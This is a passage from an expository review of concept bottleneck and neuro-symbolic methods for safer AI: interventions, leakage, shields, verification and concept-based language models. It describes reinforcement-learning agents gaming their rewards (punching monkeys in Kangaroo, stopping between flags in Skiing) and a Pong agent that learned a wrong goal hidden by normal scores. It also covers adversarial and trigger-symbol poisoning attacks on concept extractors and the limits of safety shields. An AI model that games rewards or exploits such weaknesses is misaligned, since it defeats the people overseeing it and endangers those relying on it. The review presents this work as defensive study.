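Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. When the vocabulary is incomplete, a model without leakage gives worse answers and explains the task no more fully. On this view, the extra information should stay separate from the part that people correct. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by including in the training error the model's error on the answer when every concept is set to its true value. The hybrid bird model trained this way improved when people corrected its concepts.

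This is a strong argument against treating all leakage as a defect, but people using such a model would correct only the one or two values that look wrong, not every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that changing a concept to its correct value can make the answer worse, even when the conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly.

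Suppose an extractor usually gets "pedestrian" backwards in the dark, and the residual channel carries the information that it is dark. The reasoning layer can learn to reverse the concept at night. If an engineer then corrects the concept to show that a pedestrian is present, the reasoning layer reverses the correction too, and the car doesn't stop.

In tests on birds, Verghese and colleagues corrected 50 concepts in 512 random orders. Even with Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, the model did worse at some point than with no corrections in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty for every correction that raises the error reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%. Most of the harm was slight, and the new penalty cut the average worst case by more than 90%. So developers can make leaky models much safer to correct with little loss of accuracy, but they can't yet assume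 that a true correction will help.

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the score for tumour grade also reflects signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade, and the consequences could be serious.

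Right answers in tests are also weak evidence of safety if the "pedestrian" score can encode whether the car is on a test track, because the system could then behave differently on the road. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about leakage under changed conditions and about learned shortcuts are legitimate, but sets them aside because they apply to neural networks in general. That is fair in a debate about interpretability, but the worries still matter for safety, because a symbolic bottleneck is supposed to be safer than neural networks in general.

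How much leakage to accept therefore depends on what the concepts are for. In a bird-identification app, a residual channel that adds 26 percentage points of accuracy is probably worth having. In a car, "pedestrian" should reach a fixed rule as a hard value. Engineers might still keep a residual channel for unlisted hazards such as fallen trees, but allow it only to make the car stop. The channel could then cause needless braking but could never override "pedestrian".

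## Correcting a model through its concepts

Researchers call it an intervention when a person changes a concept's value by hand, usually to correct it, and then recomputes the decision. Developers can also correct a model more permanently by changing which concepts or rules it may use.

### One correction, step by step

Take the earlier case of the red shop sign, with the dashcam model's usual outputs of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". An intervention works like this:

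1. The concept extractor processes the image as usual, and the reasoning layer computes a 0.92 chance of "stop".
2. A person compares the concept values with the image and sees that there is no traffic light.
3. The person changes "red light" from 0.9 to 0 and leaves "pedestrian" at 0.2.
4. The reasoning layer repeats its calculation with the new values:

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2

The extractor doesn't run again and the model's weights don't change, so the car will make the same mistake the next time it passes the sign unless someone retrains the model.

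People can also use interventions to test hypothetical cases, for example by setting "pedestrian" to 1 on an empty road to check that the car would stop. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value in the model, not the world. If swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it, reducing the swelling won't cure the arthritis, but giving the model the true value for swelling can still improve its estimate of the arthritis's severity.

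### How much corrections help

Koh and colleagues simulated a perfect expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. On the knee X-rays, they corrected the ten clinical signs in a fixed order chosen using separate data. Correcting the first two signs reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

On the bird photographs, each correction covered a group of related attributes, so one answer about wing colour corrected every wing-colour attribute. The groups to correct were chosen at random, and accuracy rose substantially only after several corrections.

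The bird result is probably too optimistic, because the cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species, so correcting all the attributes almost amounts to telling the model the species. The X-ray result is better evidence. Koh and colleagues thought that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would require more careful human studies.

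The benefit also depends on how developers train the model. Without corrections, the independently trained X-ray model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten signs were correct, because its reasoning layer had learned from true values. A jointly trained model that gave the concept labels very little weight (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when the researchers corrected its concepts.

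### Choosing which concept to correct

Experts have limited time, so it matters which concepts they check first. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a well-informed choice could reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline, for the same number of corrections. The advantage varied considerably with the granularity of the corrections, for example whether they corrected single concepts or groups of concepts.

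One approach, which Koh and colleagues suggested for future work, is to ask a person about the concept expected to reveal the most about the answer. In the dashcam example, a 0.92 chance of "stop" leaves 0.40 bits of uncertainty about the decision. The table shows what happens if a person checks one concept, assuming the extractor's probabilities are right.

| Concept checked | Chance of "stop" if present | Chance of "stop" if absent | Average uncertainty left |
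| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Red light" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.07 bits |
| "Pedestrian" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.38 bits |

The person should check "red light" first, even though the extractor is less certain about "pedestrian". As long as a red light is likely, the car will probably stop whether or not anyone is crossing. If there is no red light, the decision depends only on "pedestrian", and the person should check it before the car moves.

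This method has a serious weakness for safety. If the extractor outputs 0.01 for a pedestrian who is really there, the calculation treats the concept as almost settled and is unlikely to select it for checking. The most dangerous errors may therefore go unchecked. Sensible precautions would be to add some random checks and to check "pedestrian" more often than the calculation recommends.

### Why a true correction can fail

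One cause of failure is leakage, because replacing a score with the true value erases any extra information that the reasoning layer was using.

A corrected value can also be unlike any the reasoning layer was trained on. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass on logits, and no finite logit corresponds to complete certainty. A huge number such as 100 for "pedestrian" could outweigh every other concept in a weighted sum. The researchers instead used the 95th percentile of values in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

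They also trained a joint model whose reasoning layer received probabilities, which people can set directly to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, up from 19.9%.

Another problem is that concepts depend on each other. Suppose the extractor mistakes a green traffic light for a red one. If an engineer sets "red light" to 0 but leaves "green light" at 0.08, the concepts now describe a traffic light that is probably neither red nor green. That combination may never have appeared in the training data of a learned reasoning layer.

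A model that represents how concepts depend on each other can update the rest automatically. Suppose it gives "red only" a probability of 0.9, "green only" 0.08 and "neither" 0.02. Once someone rules out red, the probability of green becomes

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8

This saves the engineer a second correction, but a mistaken correction would spread in the same way.

### Corrections in unfamiliar conditions

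People most need to correct a model when its input is unusual, such as a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still read. A bottleneck can help in new conditions even without corrections. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species had its own type of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models had learned each attribute against many backgrounds, because many species share it.

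But corrections can stop working in unfamiliar conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested this by adding random specks to photographs. Even after they corrected every concept, a model with concept embeddings was much less accurate on the noisy images than on clean ones, while a plain bottleneck was equally accurate on both.

In a plain bottleneck, correcting all the concepts replaces everything the reasoning layer receives, so the noise no longer affects the decision. In an embedding model, a correction only selects the vector for "present" or "absent", and the network computed both vectors from the noisy image. The noise can spoil the decision by making the unnamed information in these vectors unlike anything in training. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, and a residual channel can cause it too.

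Developers can't simply go back to plain bottlenecks, because these lose a lot of accuracy when the vocabulary is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM that uses less of the extra information when its concepts are uncertain. For each concept, it learns a fixed vector g for "present" and another for "absent", and adds an image-specific part r(x) to each:

v = g + (1 − H(p)) r(x)

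Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its entropy in bits. The model keeps 92% of the image-specific part at p = 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. This helps because noisy images tend to produce uncertain concepts, but it would presumably protect less if the extractor were confidently wrong about a strange image.

The researchers also train the model to handle corrections. During training, they replace each predicted concept with its true value a quarter of the time and randomly remove some image-specific parts. They add a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values and the model has only the fixed vectors.

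On clean images, MixCEM responded to corrections as well as or better than IntCEM, an earlier model designed for this purpose, and trained faster. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% higher than with ordinary embeddings and 41% higher than with IntCEM.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also set a useful minimum standard: after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images, but fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on celebrity faces, where the researchers suspect the concept labels were unreliable. MixCEM also can't help much when an image is too damaged for the expert to read.

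### When the person is wrong

All these experiments use true labels as corrections, but real people make mistakes. On the bird photographs, the attributes the models predicted matched the cleaned labels far more often than the paid workers' original labels did. By that measure, a worker who re-entered every attribute would probably introduce more errors than they removed. People should correct a concept only when they can judge it more reliably than the model.

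*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared models by how closely each concept was tied to the right evidence in the image. Models with closer ties gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones. A symbolic bottleneck should respond this way, but this makes it more important to control who can change a value and to record each change.

Fatigue is likely to make this worse. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct values in a row may approve the next one without looking. A radiologist can take time over a difficult case, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so correcting individual values seems much better suited to medicine than to driving. For a car, engineers would do better to find a recurring mistake in recordings and fix its cause.

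### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Researchers made a correction of this more permanent kind to an agent that plays Pong, a 1970s video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A SCoBot chooses each move in three stages:

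1. It lists the objects on the screen with properties such as their position.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree chooses an action by comparing these values with thresholds.

The researchers first trained a small neural network for the third stage by trial and error, then converted it into the tree.

The Pong agent played well, but its tree showed that, in the example the researchers examined, it chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. It did this because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

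To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while letting it play as before. The SCoBot's performance fell to the level of random play. So did that of ordinary deep learning agents, which suggests they had the same problem. An existing interpretability method had not revealed it, because its maps of the screen areas that mattered to the ordinary agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible.

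To fix this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play both with and without a visible opponent. The table shows its score in the normal game, along with three other games where the researchers changed the concepts or rewards.

| Game | Random play | Human | Ordinary agent | SCoBot before changes | SCoBot after changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
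| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,336 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |

The Pong scores before and after the fix are almost identical, so nobody could have found the problem from the score in the normal game. This is probably the best small example of the safety case for a symbolic bottleneck. The agent had learned the wrong goal, its behaviour looked fine in ordinary tests, and people found the fault by reading its concepts and then corrected the fault.

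In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earned more points. Delfosse and colleagues used the agent's concepts to write an extra reward for moving towards the baby, and the agent then completed the level.

The same technique failed at first in Skiing. The researchers rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed. Readable concepts make it easier to write such a reward, but they don't ensure that the reward expresses what people want. The drop in the Boxing score suggests that removing concepts can also hurt performance.

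Pong was an easy case in some ways, because the agent read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory and did not have to recognise them on the screen. In a separate test, the researchers made the detector miss 5% of objects and added small errors to the positions. Neural versions of the agents still learned well on every game except Kangaroo.

Correcting the Pong agent was also easier because it can play without seeing its opponent. Suppose a driving agent learns to stop whenever the car in front stops, and ignores the traffic light. Engineers can't delete the concept "car in front", because the agent needs it to avoid collisions. They could instead remove a particular relation, as SCoBots allow, or train the agent on scenes where the car in front runs a red light.

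### Newer agents and world models

Later work tries to avoid using the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes SCoBots that take the screen image as input when playing Atari games. Their object detectors learn without labels, and a set of rules chooses the actions.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to world models, which predict what will happen after each action. A neural network turns an image of a small grid world into concepts such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2". Rules written by people then predict how these concepts change. One rule is that an agent that moves right enters the next cell unless a wall blocks it.

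The network learns without labels for individual concepts. It gets only a few yes-or-no labels for each recorded sequence of moves, such as whether the agent reached the goal. It must also satisfy the rules, which creates a risk of reasoning shortcuts. One rule says that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall on its right. The network could satisfy this rule by never detecting the agent. Training prevents this by letting the rule change the network's "wall" concept but not its "agent" concept.

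To plan, the model starts from the first image, uses the rules to predict the effects of different actions, and adjusts the actions until they satisfy the goal. If the world changes, people can correct the model by editing a rule, without retraining the network. In one test, a door that used to stay open started opening and closing at every step, crushing any agent in the doorway.

Andreoni and colleagues report that their model identified concepts much more accurately than a purely neural model and another neuro-symbolic one, and that its plans were significantly more robust, including in unfamiliar environments. But the model needs a complete set of correct rules for a fully visible world with no randomness, and nobody could write such a set for a city street.

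### Correcting the driver's expectations

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional have also tried named concepts in a real car. They published their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature* in 2026. They started with a neural network that had learned to plan a car's movements by imitating human drivers. They replaced its last layer with a concept classifier, which identifies the type of driving situation, followed by a new layer that helps choose the car's movements. They trained these two parts together and left the rest of the network unchanged. On a large driving benchmark, the system could identify the concepts without making the driving worse.

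The team then demonstrated three situations on a real car in which the person in the driver's seat misunderstood what the planner was doing, and the displayed concepts corrected the misunderstanding. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that the explanations helped drivers predict how the car would behave in surprising situations.

Here the concepts corrected the person's expectations, not the car's decision. This is more modest than changing "red light" to 0, but it suits driving better, because a driver who expects a mistake can be ready to brake. Three situations are enough to show that such explanations can help, but not how often, or whether drivers would keep reading them after months of uneventful trips.

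## Enforcing safety rules and verifying behaviour

In the Motional tests, named concepts helped a person predict what the car would do. A shield uses concepts to control the car directly. It checks each of an agent's proposed actions against written rules, then blocks unsafe ones or makes them less likely. Engineers can also try to prove in advance that a model obeys a rule for every input in a given range.

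### How a shield works

The simplest shield only accepts or rejects the actions an agent proposes. If there is an obstacle ahead and the agent proposes accelerating, the shield rejects this and the agent must propose another action. Such a shield treats every action as either safe or unsafe, so it can't use the information that an obstacle is 80% likely.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, designed a shield that can. It works in four steps:

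1. The agent's network gives each possible action a probability.
2. A concept extractor gives each safety-relevant concept a probability, such as 0.8 for "obstacle in front".
3. The rules turn these concept probabilities into the probability that each action is safe.
4. The shield multiplies each action's probability by its chance of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

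If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, the shielded probability is

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) × π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s)

The denominator is the overall chance that the agent would act safely without the shield:

P_π(safe|s) = Σ_a P(safe|s, a) × π(a|s)

In Yang and colleagues' example, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. If an obstacle is 80% likely, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To simplify, suppose the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the agent chooses each action half the time. Without the shield, it acts safely with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. With the shield, it accelerates with probability 0.14/0.64 = 0.22, and its chance of acting safely rises to 0.84.

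Yang and colleagues prove that this formula never makes an agent less safe, as measured by the shield's own rules and probabilities. But the agent in the example still accelerates about one time in five, even though accelerating will probably cause a crash. Engineers who want a firm limit would also need to set a threshold, for example by blocking any action with less than a 95% chance of being safe.

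### Shields during training

Agents that learn by trial and error can do damage while they learn. Marra and colleagues consider shields particularly important when an agent's errors have physical or social consequences.

A shield that only rejects actions can interfere with learning. The learning algorithm updates the agent as if it had freely chosen the accepted action, and the agent learns nothing from the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues' shield consists of differentiable rules, so the training signal can pass through it. They also add a semantic loss of

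−ln P_π⁺(safe|s)

which is zero for a completely safe agent and about 0.17 for the shielded agent in the example.

They tested the method on three simple games: one in which the agent collects stars while avoiding fires, a version of Pac-Man with moving ghosts, and a racing game in which the car has to stay off the grass. They counted every broken rule from the start of training. With perfect sensors, their agent broke 50.2% fewer rules than an unshielded agent and 25.7% fewer than one with a reject-only shield. With noisy sensors that were more than 99% accurate, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. The agent's scores were similar to or slightly better than the others'. This is a useful improvement, but the agent still broke about half as many rules as the unshielded one.

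The racing game also showed that a strict shield can be worse than no shield if its symbols leave out something important. The sensors detected grass near the car but not the car's inertia. Even with perfect sensor readings, the agent with the reject-only shield broke 18% more rules than the unshielded agent. Yang and colleagues' agent broke about half as many as the unshielded one.

Developers can discard the shield after training or keep it as a monitor, as Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues point out in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). For safety, they should keep it, because training alone doesn't enforce the rules.

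### Looking further ahead

An action can be safe now and still lead to trouble later. A car that accelerates towards a green light may be unable to stop when the light turns red. Yang and colleagues extended their Pac-Man shield to check several steps ahead. This reduced violations, but the computation soon became very slow.

| Steps ahead | Size of the rule circuit | Time to evaluate it | Violations (relative scale) |
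| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | No result |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this drawback by shielding whole manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". A manoeuvre is safe only if every step is. If it has ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.98, the whole is safe with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

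The steps depend on how the world responds, which the agent can't calculate without a complete model of its environment. Instead, a second network learns to estimate the safety of each manoeuvre from experience. After every step, training moves its estimate towards

P(safe now) × [β + (1 − β) × P(rest is safe)]

where β is the probability that the manoeuvre has ended, and the last term is the network's own current estimate for the remaining steps. If the current step is 0.98 safe, the manoeuvre isn't over and the estimate for the rest is 0.9, the target is 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882.

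The researchers tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, to imitate inertia. It broke 98% fewer rules than an agent with a step-by-step shield when it had learned the safety estimates beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned them along the way. On a larger map, the safe route required a long detour. Agents with the step-by-step shield broke few rules there but never learned to reach the goal, while the new agent reliably reached it.

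Ascari and colleagues assumed that their rules were correct and their sensors were perfect. One of their rules is that standing still is always safe, which was true in their city but would be false on a motorway.

### A perfect rule with an imperfect detector

Suppose a car's shield always enforces the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian", but its detector misses 2% of pedestrians. In those encounters, "pedestrian" is 0, so the shield allows "go" and the car drives on. The car therefore breaks the rule in 2% of encounters, even if the shield has been proved to enforce it.

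These misses add up. If they are independent, the chance of getting through 100 encounters without one is about 13%. Looking at several video frames helps, but less than it might seem, since a detector that misses someone because of their dark clothes will probably miss them in the next frame too.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) designed a shield that accounts for perception errors. It starts with confidence intervals for the error rates, estimated from labelled data. For example, if a detector missed 20 out of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, the standard 95% interval for its true miss rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. The shield then works out every belief about the situation consistent with these intervals and with what the agent has observed and done. It allows only actions that are likely enough to be safe under all of these beliefs.

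One of their numerical examples can be restated for a road. Suppose the chance that the road is clear is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the detector now outputs "clear". It does this with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the road is clear, and 0.2 to 0.4 when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible chance that the road is clear is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If "go" must be at least 60% likely to be safe, the shield blocks it, because 0.54 is too low.

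With this shield, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

Here β is the required probability that an action is on the list of safe ones, and γ is the probability that a listed action keeps the system safe. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%, though the actual probability may be much higher. The guarantee also depends on the intervals containing the true error rates, which holds only at a chosen confidence level, and it can fail if those rates change after deployment, for example in fog.

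The researchers compared this shield with a simpler one that used a single estimate of each error rate. They set both to minimise failures. A run counted as stuck if the shield blocked every action.

| Task | Single estimate: failed / stuck | Range of estimates: failed / stuck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping an aircraft on a taxiway | 35.5% / 15.5% | 25.5% / 21.5% |
| Avoiding obstacles on a grid | 16% / 52% | 6% / 80% |

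The new shield reduced failures but got stuck more often, and in the second task it blocked most runs. These tasks had only 16 and 50 possible states. The calculation was too slow for two other tasks, with 82 and 344 states, so the method is far from able to handle a city street.

Scarbro and colleagues' earlier design had the same trade-off. Its detector outputs a set of possible situations that should contain the true one with, say, 99% probability, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In Scarbro and Mangal's comparison on the taxiway task, the setting with the fewest failures still failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and call for help, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't safely do the same.

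### Proving that a network stops

A shield checks actions one at a time, while verification tries to prove that a property holds for many inputs at once, including untested ones.

To prove that a car stops whenever a pedestrian is present, engineers have to define "pedestrian present" in terms of the input, and nobody can do this pixel by pixel. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) describe the same problem for stop signs and point out that anyone who could write such a definition could use it as the detector, without machine learning.

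Their solution is to use a second neural network, called a specification network, as the definition. If f is the driving network and g is a network trained to detect pedestrians, the property becomes

if g(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "stop", for every image x

The verifier translates both networks into equations, one for each neuron. It then searches for an image where g outputs "pedestrian" and f doesn't output "stop". If it finds one, it returns the image as a counterexample. If no such image exists, it has proved the property. The search is slow because many neurons output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, and the verifier may have to consider both cases for each one.

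Xie and colleagues tested this on very small networks. They shrank the traffic sign images to 16 by 16 pixels. The network they wanted to verify had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the specification network had three layers of 5. The verifier proved that whenever the specification network detected a particular sign, the other network identified it too. With handwritten digits, the same kind of property failed in every test that finished. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy this property, and they suspect the proofs for traffic signs succeeded because of the low resolution.

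A counterexample can also be an image that would never occur on a road. To exclude such images, Xie and colleagues suggest adding a network that redraws its input and usually redraws unfamiliar images badly. The property then covers only images that this network redraws well. This makes the results more useful, but the proof now relies on another network to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

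### Proving the wrong thing

The proof covers only what the specification network classifies as a pedestrian. If this network actually responds to red lights, and the driving network also stops only at red lights, the proof could succeed even though the car would not stop for a pedestrian when the light is green.

| On the road | Specification network detects "pedestrian"? | What the car does | Does the property hold? |
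| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | Goes | Yes |
| Red light | Yes | Stops | Yes |
| Pedestrian | No | Goes | Yes |
| Red light and pedestrian | Yes | Stops | Yes |

The property holds in every case, so the verifier can prove that the car stops whenever the model detects a "pedestrian". But the model applies that label to red lights, so the proof, though correct, shows that the car stops at red lights. The car still drives at every pedestrian who crosses at a green light. Marconato and colleagues warn that this kind of verification can't be trusted when concepts are wrongly grounded.

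A separate specification network is still a harder test than the model's own "pedestrian" variable, because the proof fails if the model misses a pedestrian that the specification network detects. The proof does not cover pedestrians that both networks miss, so Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably giving it a different design.

### How far a small change can spread

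Engineers can also ask the narrower question of whether a tiny change to a given image could change the decision. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) answer this for the extractor and the rules together in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They allow every pixel to change by up to ε and calculate how far this could move each later value.

Suppose this gives a range of 0.85 to 0.95 for "red light" and 0.1 to 0.3 for "pedestrian". The lowest chance of stopping comes from the two lowest values, and the highest from the two highest:

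1 − (0.15 × 0.9) = 0.865

1 − (0.05 × 0.7) = 0.965

The chance of stopping stays above 0.5, so no change of this size can turn "stop" into "go". This is a certified bound.

Finding the exact range is much harder when there are many concepts, because the verifier may have to check every combination of lowest and highest values, and n concepts have 2ⁿ combinations. Manginas and colleagues instead pass the ranges through the rule circuit one operation at a time. The circuit computes r + (1 − r)p, where r is the probability of "red light" and p is the probability of "pedestrian". The first term, r, ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, and the second, (1 − r)p, ranges from 0.005 to 0.045, so the method gives a range of 0.855 to 0.995 for their sum. This is wider than the true range because the method ignores that both terms contain the same r. But the computed range always includes the true one, so a certificate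 based on it is still valid.

The faster method loses little precision. In a test with sums of five handwritten digits, it certified 76.7% of the examples, compared with 78.3% for a more exact method.

Another experiment used real dashcam images of 240 by 320 pixels. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars ahead, and another chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required braking for either hazard. The table shows how many test images the method could certify, meaning that no change up to the given size would make breaking the rules more likely than not.

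| Largest change per pixel | Certified images |
| --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each image took about 0.09 seconds, which is fast for networks of this size, but the certified changes are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004. None of the images could be certified for even a quarter of that step. The method can fail to certify images that are safe, so such a change wouldn't necessarily cause a violation. Manginas and colleagues expect much better results from networks trained to be easy to verify.

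Even a much stronger certificate of this kind would cover only small changes to particular images. It wouldn't show that the original concepts were right, or that the car would cope with a new street.

### Attacks on the concepts

Small changes to an input matter most when someone chooses them deliberately. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes attacks that make a concept bottleneck model miss a concept that is present or detect one that isn't. In a car, such an attack might make the model miss a pedestrian by changing pixels in ways a person wouldn't notice. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports that standard bottleneck models trained on bird photographs are still severely vulnerable to such attacks.

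A shield doesn't help against an attacker who falsifies the model's concept values if it uses the same values to check the rules. Giving the shield its own detector and a different sensor, such as radar, would be safer because the attacker would have to deceive both detectors.

Attackers might also tamper with the training data. For example, they could add images of pedestrians carrying a particular symbol, all labelled "no pedestrian". The extractor might then work normally except on images containing that symbol, which ordinary tests wouldn't include. Attackers have more opportunities to do this when concept labels come from outside workers or other AI models. Developers can reduce the risk by controlling who can change the data and having someone else relabel a random sample, though a small sample could easily miss a few poisoned images.

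The usual defence against pixel attacks is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it to give the right concepts anyway. Sridhar proposes a training method that makes concepts more stable under small changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a defence that smooths the concept values. These methods make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

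Certified bounds rule out attacks up to a stated size. Another option, randomised smoothing, combines a network's answers on many noisy copies of an input, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that its certificates are only probabilistic. Neither method would necessarily protect against a sticker on a traffic light, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

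### Rules for vague aims

"Stop for pedestrians" is fairly easy to write as a rule, but "do no harm" is much harder because the rule must define what counts as harm, to whom, over what period and compared with what alternative. Braking hard might save a pedestrian but injure a passenger. A car forbidden from creating any risk of harm could never move, so someone has to choose how much risk to allow, and the car needs a way to estimate it.

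Developers could train a specification network on examples that people have labelled, so that it learns to recognise harm. The written rule would then be very simple ("reject the action if it is harmful"), but, as with the concept "this plan is safe", nearly all of the decision would depend on what the network had learned.

Proponents reply that a useful guarantee doesn't have to cover every kind of harm. Marra and colleagues suggest that when full certification isn't feasible, developers can certify individual components, bound probabilities, or give guarantees for stated operating conditions. A carmaker might guarantee only that, in daylight and at under 50 km/h, its car won't enter an occupied crossing.

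Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply the specification networks. Companies then couldn't choose a convenient definition of "pedestrian", and outsiders could examine the official one. But an error in the official network could affect every product tested with it.

These replies are more convincing for cars and industrial machines than for a system that gives advice, where the harm depends on what people do with that advice.

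## Applying the design to language models

A language model may have to write about anything, so nobody can list all the concepts it needs. Some researchers have limited the model to a narrow task. Others have built a very large vocabulary of concepts and supplemented it with unnamed information. Still others have had the model translate each problem into logic for a separate solver.

### Concept bottlenecks for text

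Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a model scores every possible token and picks from the highest-scoring ones. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built models with named concepts for classifying and generating text (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, 2024).

The classifiers work much like Koh and colleagues' image models, but with text instead of photographs. In the generator, neurons that stand for concepts help choose the next words. Sun and colleagues report that their classifiers were competitive with ordinary language models and sometimes better. They also report that people could use the generator's concept neurons to detect harmful content, steer the text and make the model unlearn unwanted concepts.

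In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang describes such models as usually limited to simple similarity matching in one domain. That may be enough for sorting messages into harmful and harmless, but not for a general assistant.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried to extend the idea to general text. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes its model, Steerling-8B, as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company built the model and its concept library, Atlas. They made the library in four steps:

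1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model tagged each chunk with words and phrases. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hang together.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
4. They trained a small model to assign the resulting concepts to any text, and used it to label the 11 billion chunks of the training data.

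*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a small human check of the concept names. Raters saw words typical of a concept and scored how well different names fitted them, from 1 to 5. Across 34 concepts, the library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72, so the library's names probably describe their clusters well. The labels on individual chunks are noisier. When a language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new chunks, the average was 2.94, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

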